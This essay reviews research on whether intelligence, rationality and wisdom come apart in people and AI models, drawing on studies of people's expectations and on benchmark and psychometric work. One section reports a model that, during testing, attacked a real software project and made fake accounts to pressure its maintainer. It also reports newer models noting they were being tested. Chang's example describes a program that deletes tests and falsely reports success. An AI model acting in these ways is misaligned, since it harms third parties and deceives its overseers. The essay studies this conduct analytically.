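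Heylighen argues convincingly that a capable agent needs a sense of what is relevant, but an agent can have that sense without being good. Chess programs defeat every human player without examining all possible games, and the way they select moves to examine involves no ethics. Con artists are very good at noticing what is relevant to a fraud. He also assumes that the texts models learn from mostly express acceptable values, but people have also written plenty of propaganda and crime fiction. His argument therefore counts more against a paperclip maximizer than against a machine like Martin, who has a full set of human values but some very bad priorities.

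The argument is also about how people currently build AI, so it supports a claim about what such systems tend to be like, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. Dung draws a different lesson from current methods. He gives tentative reasons to expect that Bostrom's thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with something like today's machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns more reward.

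#### The case for separation

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, defends the opposite view. He defines intelligence as optimizing a given goal and wisdom as asking whether to optimize it at all. One of his examples is a program told to clean up a collection of software. It deletes the tests that would have revealed errors, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The program carries out the instruction skillfully but leaves the software less reliable.

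Chang considers the objection that wisdom is only what sufficient intelligence looks like. A very intelligent agent would take a long view, consider the people it affects and avoid irreversible damage, because all of these matter for reaching almost any goal. He calls this the intelligence-completeness thesis and gives four arguments against it:

1. As long as the goal stays fixed, getting better at pursuing it does not give a system the authority to question it.
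2. According to the orthogonality thesis, an arbitrarily intelligent system could have a catastrophic goal.
3. Either quality can occur without the other. The cleanup program is capable but unwise, while Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, needed no further thought to stay safe.
4. Language models have become much more capable, but they still make things up and flatter their users.

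The second argument assumes the orthogonality thesis, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that thesis. The third is doubtful because Odysseus needed a good deal of intelligence to plan for his own weakness. The fourth shows that greater capability has not eliminated these faults, but they could still have become rarer. The first is the best of the four and is close to Häggström's point about paperclips.

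The objection is partly right. Chang's definition of wisdom requires a system to settle, before it acts, how far ahead it looks, whose interests it counts and which losses it treats as irreversible. A paperclip maximizer would look very far ahead and take great care to avoid irreversible losses of paperclips. Capability could therefore bring much of the foresight and the caution about irreversible losses. It would not bring concern for other people's interests, because a system can predict exactly how its actions affect people without giving their interests any weight.

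Chang concedes that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp. A system that learns from human deliberation may pick up habits of reasoning that look wise, as Heylighen expects, but Chang doubts they would hold up in unfamiliar situations or under deliberate attack. Researchers can test this on AI models.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

Readers of Sternberg's invented letters hardly distinguished an intelligent person from a wise one. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), the psychologists Myers and Everett examined whether people make a similar inference about machines. They ran nine experiments with about 3,900 participants, mostly in Britain, and registered their plans in advance.

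In one experiment, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants told that intelligence was high expected more morality than those told it was low, whether they read about Tom or OmegaAI. Described intelligence accounted for about 12% of the variance in expected morality.

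"Moral" could mean understanding what is right or wanting to do it. Understanding might well improve with intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect better motives. Myers and Everett therefore separated the two in later experiments. They defined moral competence as knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and being able to justify an action, and moral motivation as wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants to take intelligence to mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

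In one of these experiments, 362 people first rated Tom or OmegaAI as very unintelligent. They then read that a breakthrough (a pill for Tom, an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI) had raised his or its intelligence to a superhuman level, and rated him or it again. The average changes on a scale from 1 to 7, worked out from the published estimates, were:

| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
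| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Participants thus expected that a machine that had become better at reaching its goals, whatever they were, would also care more about people. They expected a much smaller improvement in Tom's motives and trusted him hardly any more than before. Myers and Everett then asked another 365 people directly what effect the breakthrough would have, and these people also expected better motives from both Tom and the machine.

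Part of the effect may come from the machine's low starting intelligence, since a very unintelligent machine may seem broken rather than immoral. OmegaAI began 1.8 points below Tom in trustworthiness and ended level with him. But in two smaller experiments, the machine started out comparable to current AI models, and participants still expected the more intelligent version to be more moral. Participants also knew little about the machine except its intelligence, as with Sternberg's readers and Gerald, so they might have given up the inference easily if they had learned more.

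The more intelligent machine seemed more dangerous to participants in some experiments, less dangerous in others and equally dangerous in the rest. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a more intelligent machine to have both better intentions and a greater capacity for harm, and that these expectations partly cancel out. People also do not welcome every kind of superhuman intellect. In an earlier study that Myers and Everett cite, participants associated superhuman abilities with immorality when a person had gained them through brain technology.

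This suggests caution about the intuition that a brilliant machine would surely know better than to harm us, though it has no bearing on whether the orthogonality thesis is true. People have much the same intuition when they know almost nothing about the machine. Myers and Everett add that the intuition may be roughly correct for current commercial AI systems, since more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgments. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training and worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need to fund that training.

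## Whether the three qualities separate in AI models

People tend to expect a more intelligent machine to have better motives. Researchers can check this by testing AI models' ability, rationality and wisdom, as psychologists do with people. Many tests measure models' ability, but few studies have given models an established wisdom test scored by trained human raters. It is also uncertain what a test designed for people measures in a machine.

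### A general factor among models

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as science questions, mathematics problems or programming exercises. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. All 28 pairwise correlations among eight of the benchmarks were positive, ranging from .42 to .96 and averaging .82.

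Krakauer also looked for a general factor by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, this sum accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% that g typically accounts for in people. The figures from larger samples are lower but still high. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance on ten benchmarks across 156 models. In a 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the general factor accounted for about 66%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation between benchmarks as .73 in Ilić and Gignac's study and .56 in an earlier one with 29 models.

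The factor may have weakened since developers began training models to reason at length before they answer. Krakauer analyzed four benchmarks separately for each period:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance the general factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
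| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

The large drop in the last row comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional. Unrelated scores would typically give about 60% with four models and 70% with three, so we can conclude little from the first and last rows. With seven or eight models, unrelated scores would give less than 50%, so chance probably doesn't explain the middle rows.

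#### What the factor means

Benchmark scores may correlate because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, just as shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. This can't be the whole explanation, because the factor was also strong among eight models released within about a year. But most models learn from much the same text, and developers tune them to do well on known benchmarks, which could also make scores correlate. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a statistical summary of the scores from a single capacity that causes them, as psychologists do with g.

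Ilić and Gignac think the scores reflect achievement rather than intelligence, and that they resemble crystallized more than fluid intelligence. If so, models should do fairly well on tests like the Berlin one, because people's scores on it also correlate more strongly with crystallized than with fluid intelligence.

The general factor makes it more plausible that a model far ahead of people in some fields would be ahead in many. It does not show whether judgment about goals is one of those fields, because these benchmarks mostly use questions that graders can mark right or wrong. Even if wisdom ratings rose along with benchmark scores, greater capability might not be the cause, because developers train each new model to be both more capable and better behaved. A better test would compare models that differ in capability but have had the same training in how to behave.

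### Rationality tasks

In 2023, researchers gave language models problems like the bat and ball. PsyPost's *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors* reports that older models gave the tempting wrong answers, whereas GPT-4 did better than people. Springer Nature Communities' *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports much the same progression. The problems are famous, and the newer models may have learned the solutions from their training text, so neither result shows how the models reached their answers.

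Games against an opponent who adapts are harder to memorize. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used one in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. An employee decides whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. Language models and 67 people played the employee against a program that anticipated their reactions. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points and did about as well as the people. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, but 27.8 when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

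This resembles the problem about Jack, Anne and George, which most people can solve once they know they have to consider both cases. GPT-4.1 apparently could reason about the employer but didn't do so unprompted. But the same instruction also raised a Gemini model's score from 14.2 to 22.4, even though that model's predictions were worse than chance. So the instruction must have helped in some other way too.

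Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against opponents of increasing sophistication. It adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and outperformed people. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study in which models came closer than people to mathematically optimal play. The models showed good instrumental rationality in both studies, but the researchers supplied the goal of winning points. Optimal play also isn't always the best strategy against people, because they often don't play optimally themselves.

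#### Biases in moral decisions

Models do worse when nothing in a question signals that its wording might mislead them. In 2025 the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and favored inaction more strongly when a rule conflicted with a better outcome.

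In a further study, most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", whatever the question. For example, a model may answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet about it, so its advice depends on the wording. This bias resembles a framing effect, but people did not show it.

Cheung and her colleagues traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, because models without that training did not show them in the same way. Stanovich attributes people's framing errors to avoiding mental effort. A model and a person can therefore make similar errors for unrelated reasons, and giving the model more time to think might not correct its errors.

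The models in that research are now old, but more recent work also finds inconsistent judgments. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), models and human experts rated how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and decided whether each person qualified for disability benefits. Both groups made decisions that didn't fit their own ratings.

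### Wisdom tasks and advice

The closest thing to a wisdom test for models is a comparison of advice. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took 50 questions about social dilemmas from ten advice columns. They showed 404 people one question each, with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. People rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. ChatGPT's answers were longer, but the result was the same in a second survey that matched them to the columnists' in length.

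These raters were ordinary readers with no training in applying a definition of wisdom, so advice they found "balanced" was not necessarily wise. Columnists write partly to entertain, so they may not be the best comparison for a model. Raters also shouldn't know who wrote each answer, because people tend to prefer human advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants said in advance how much they would prefer human or AI advice, on a scale where 50 meant no preference and 100 a full preference for humans. They averaged 63, and preferred humans most strongly for advice about dating and relationships. Lennart Meincke, who has studied the same question, told Knowledge at Wharton that this preference falls sharply once people see how good the AI's answers are.

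Other tests cover parts of wisdom and score the answers against a key. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* reports on a test with 12 scenarios, each with four possible responses. Five chatbots and 276 well-educated applicants for pilot training tried to pick the responses that 109 experts considered best and worst. Claude, Microsoft Copilot and you.com's assistant did significantly better than the applicants, but ChatGPT and Gemini did not. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, six models beat the human average on five tests by a wide margin. Both results suggest that at least some models can identify how people feel and which responses experts recommend. Martin, the adviser who manipulates his aunt, would probably do well on these tests too, because they don't measure what someone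 uses this ability for.

*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) scored nine families of models on practical wisdom and four other virtues. Practical wisdom had the highest average, 90.4 out of 100, compared with 78.0 for courage and 76.9 for temperance. Every family scored at least 87.4 for practical wisdom. If nearly every model scores close to the maximum, the test can't show whether more capable models are wiser.

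None of these studies used the Berlin problems or the task in which raters score wise reasoning about conflicts. A model would probably do well on both, because people score higher on them by mentioning many relevant considerations. Some recent benchmarks reward this even more directly. *D2VBench* (2026) has a language model compare each answer to an everyday dilemma with a list of reasons and give a point for every reason the answer covers. A model that always lists a dozen considerations could get a high score without being able to tell which ones matter.

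#### A test that separates judgment from thoroughness

Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes a measure in which a model gives advice in several stages as the situation changes. The model should reconsider if, for example, an audit uncovers a new risk, but not if a user just repeats the same demand more forcefully. It would earn credit for sticking to its advice only if that advice was sound. Length, cautious phrases and lists of affected people would earn no credit unless they change the decision.

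Suppose a hospital manager asks a model whether to share patient data with a research group, and the model advises against it because the researchers could identify patients. If the manager insists, the model should give the same advice, though one that flatters its users would give in. If the hospital then removes the identifying details, the model should reconsider, which a model that never changes its advice would fail to do.

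Piran hasn't yet shown that the measure predicts good decisions better than ability tests do, which is what Ritchie demanded of rationality tests. This will be hard to test because there are few independent developers. In a simplified simulation, a study with eight model families had only a 51% chance of detecting a real improvement in prediction, and one with twelve had a 74% chance. Testing the same models more often doesn't solve this problem. For example, Sohail and colleagues report results for 2,099 "agents", but these were repeated runs of a few models.

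### What human tests measure in a model

An IQ score means little if the person saw the answers in advance, and language models may have seen the answers to almost any published test. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this data contamination in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing for language models. Researchers can reduce it by writing new questions with the same structure. This is easy for the bat-and-ball problem but harder for a life problem, because its details are part of what makes it difficult.

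Ye and colleagues warn that small changes in the wording of an instruction can alter a model's answers, and that asking a model to play a role can change the values it expresses. Psychologists usually assume that a trait stays fairly stable while they measure it. If the same model gives kind advice as a "trusted grandmother" and ruthless advice as a "corporate lawyer", it's unclear which answers show how wise the model is.

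The most basic problem is whether a quality means the same thing in a model as in a person. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a questionnaire on how much someone enjoys thinking hard. A person can answer by remembering how often they have sought out or avoided puzzles, but a model can give an equally sensible answer by predicting what a thoughtful person would write.

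Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, are more optimistic. They gave four older models a questionnaire about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to understand, and whether the respondent will keep shopping there. The answers generally met the usual standards of validity. For example, answers to questions about the same quality were correlated. The more capable models met these standards better.

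But language models don't shop on Amazon, so the questionnaire's good results can't reflect their experience as customers. The results may instead come from the procedure, in which Li and colleagues started each questionnaire with a random answer and had the model predict every later answer from the ones so far. A model that has learned which opinions go together in people will then produce orderly data about opinions it doesn't hold. A wisdom questionnaire could produce equally orderly results in a model that never acts wisely.

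A stricter check is whether a model's test answers match what it does in practice. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) made this comparison for tests of sexism, racism and morality. For morality, the researchers compared the values in models' questionnaire answers with the values in the advice those models gave on practical dilemmas. Test scores generally did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

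Models' moral judgments can also match people's less closely than they seem to. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two older models and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. These findings can both be true because a model that rated every act two points worse than people did would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

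### Stated judgment and conduct

A much more serious gap between answers and behavior appeared in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but AISI had left the model's internet access on and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no harm outside the test.

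AISI then replayed the scenario in a simulation. When the researchers asked the model separately about an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. Yet it frequently attacked in the same situations, and telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Anyone who had seen only its answers would have expected it not to attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning that the model wrote during the task. The model often concluded that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave invalid reasons. If that conclusion really led to the attacks, they resulted from epistemic irrationality in a system skilled enough to plan and carry out an elaborate attack, which would be a machine counterpart of dysrationalia.

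The written reasoning may instead be an excuse that had little influence on what the model did. The model would then be more like Martin, who knows exactly how he harms his aunt. The attack rate stayed the same after the researchers told the model its target was real, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. The model may have treated that statement as part of the simulation, or it may have given the harm little weight compared with completing the task. Either way, the model's answer to a direct question did not reliably predict what it did.

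People show this gap too. A marriage counselor may fail to follow her own advice, for example, but probably largely because of hurt feelings and pride. We have no good reason to assume that anything similar explains the gap in the model.

This situation was unusual because most users don't ask a model to hack anything and its safeguards are normally on. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly pronounced in Mythos 5. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate may therefore reflect better judgment, or only better behavior during a test. Psychologists face the same difficulty in inferring typical performance from maximal performance.

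### Whether models lag in metacognition

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann, attribute such failures to AI having become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. In their account, people use rules of thumb, stories and analogies to deal with problems that no calculation can solve. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Wise people choose well among them because they recognize what they don't know, seek out other viewpoints and notice when a usual approach doesn't fit. Johnson and colleagues call these skills perspectival metacognition and consider them the weak point of current models.

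As evidence, Johnson and colleagues cite findings that models often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and have trouble judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. In a May 2025 preprint, they stated that AI systems "are not wise". In the more careful published article, they acknowledge that models have rudimentary metacognition and can sometimes tell, for example, whether a step in an easy mathematics problem leads in the right direction.

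Several later results fit the diagnosis. Mythos 5 misjudged the strength of its evidence, if its written reasoning can be trusted. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle conflicting information, concludes that accuracy does not guarantee humility. In the disability study, the models averaged 41 on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, compared with the experts' 29, but models with higher scores did not make more consistent decisions.

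That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the models' humility scores varied so little that a relation with consistency would have been hard to detect. Their standard deviation was only 2, compared with 8 for the experts. The experts' result is more informative, since their humility scores varied widely and were still unrelated to consistency. The questionnaire may be a poor measure of humility in practice, for people as well as models.

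The game results count against part of the diagnosis. GPT-5 adapted its reasoning to each opponent better than people did, which requires some ability to infer what another player expects. Johnson and colleagues could reply that they also mean weighing other people's interests, not just predicting their moves. That distinction is fair, but it narrows their claim, because a model could then understand other viewpoints very well and still give them too little weight.

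It's also unclear whether models' metacognition is worse than most people's or only worse than their own skill at mathematics and programming. In the disability study, the human experts were inconsistent too. To show that models are less wise than people, researchers would have to give both the same unfamiliar problems, have raters judge the answers without knowing who wrote them, and then observe what each does when acting on the answer means giving something up.
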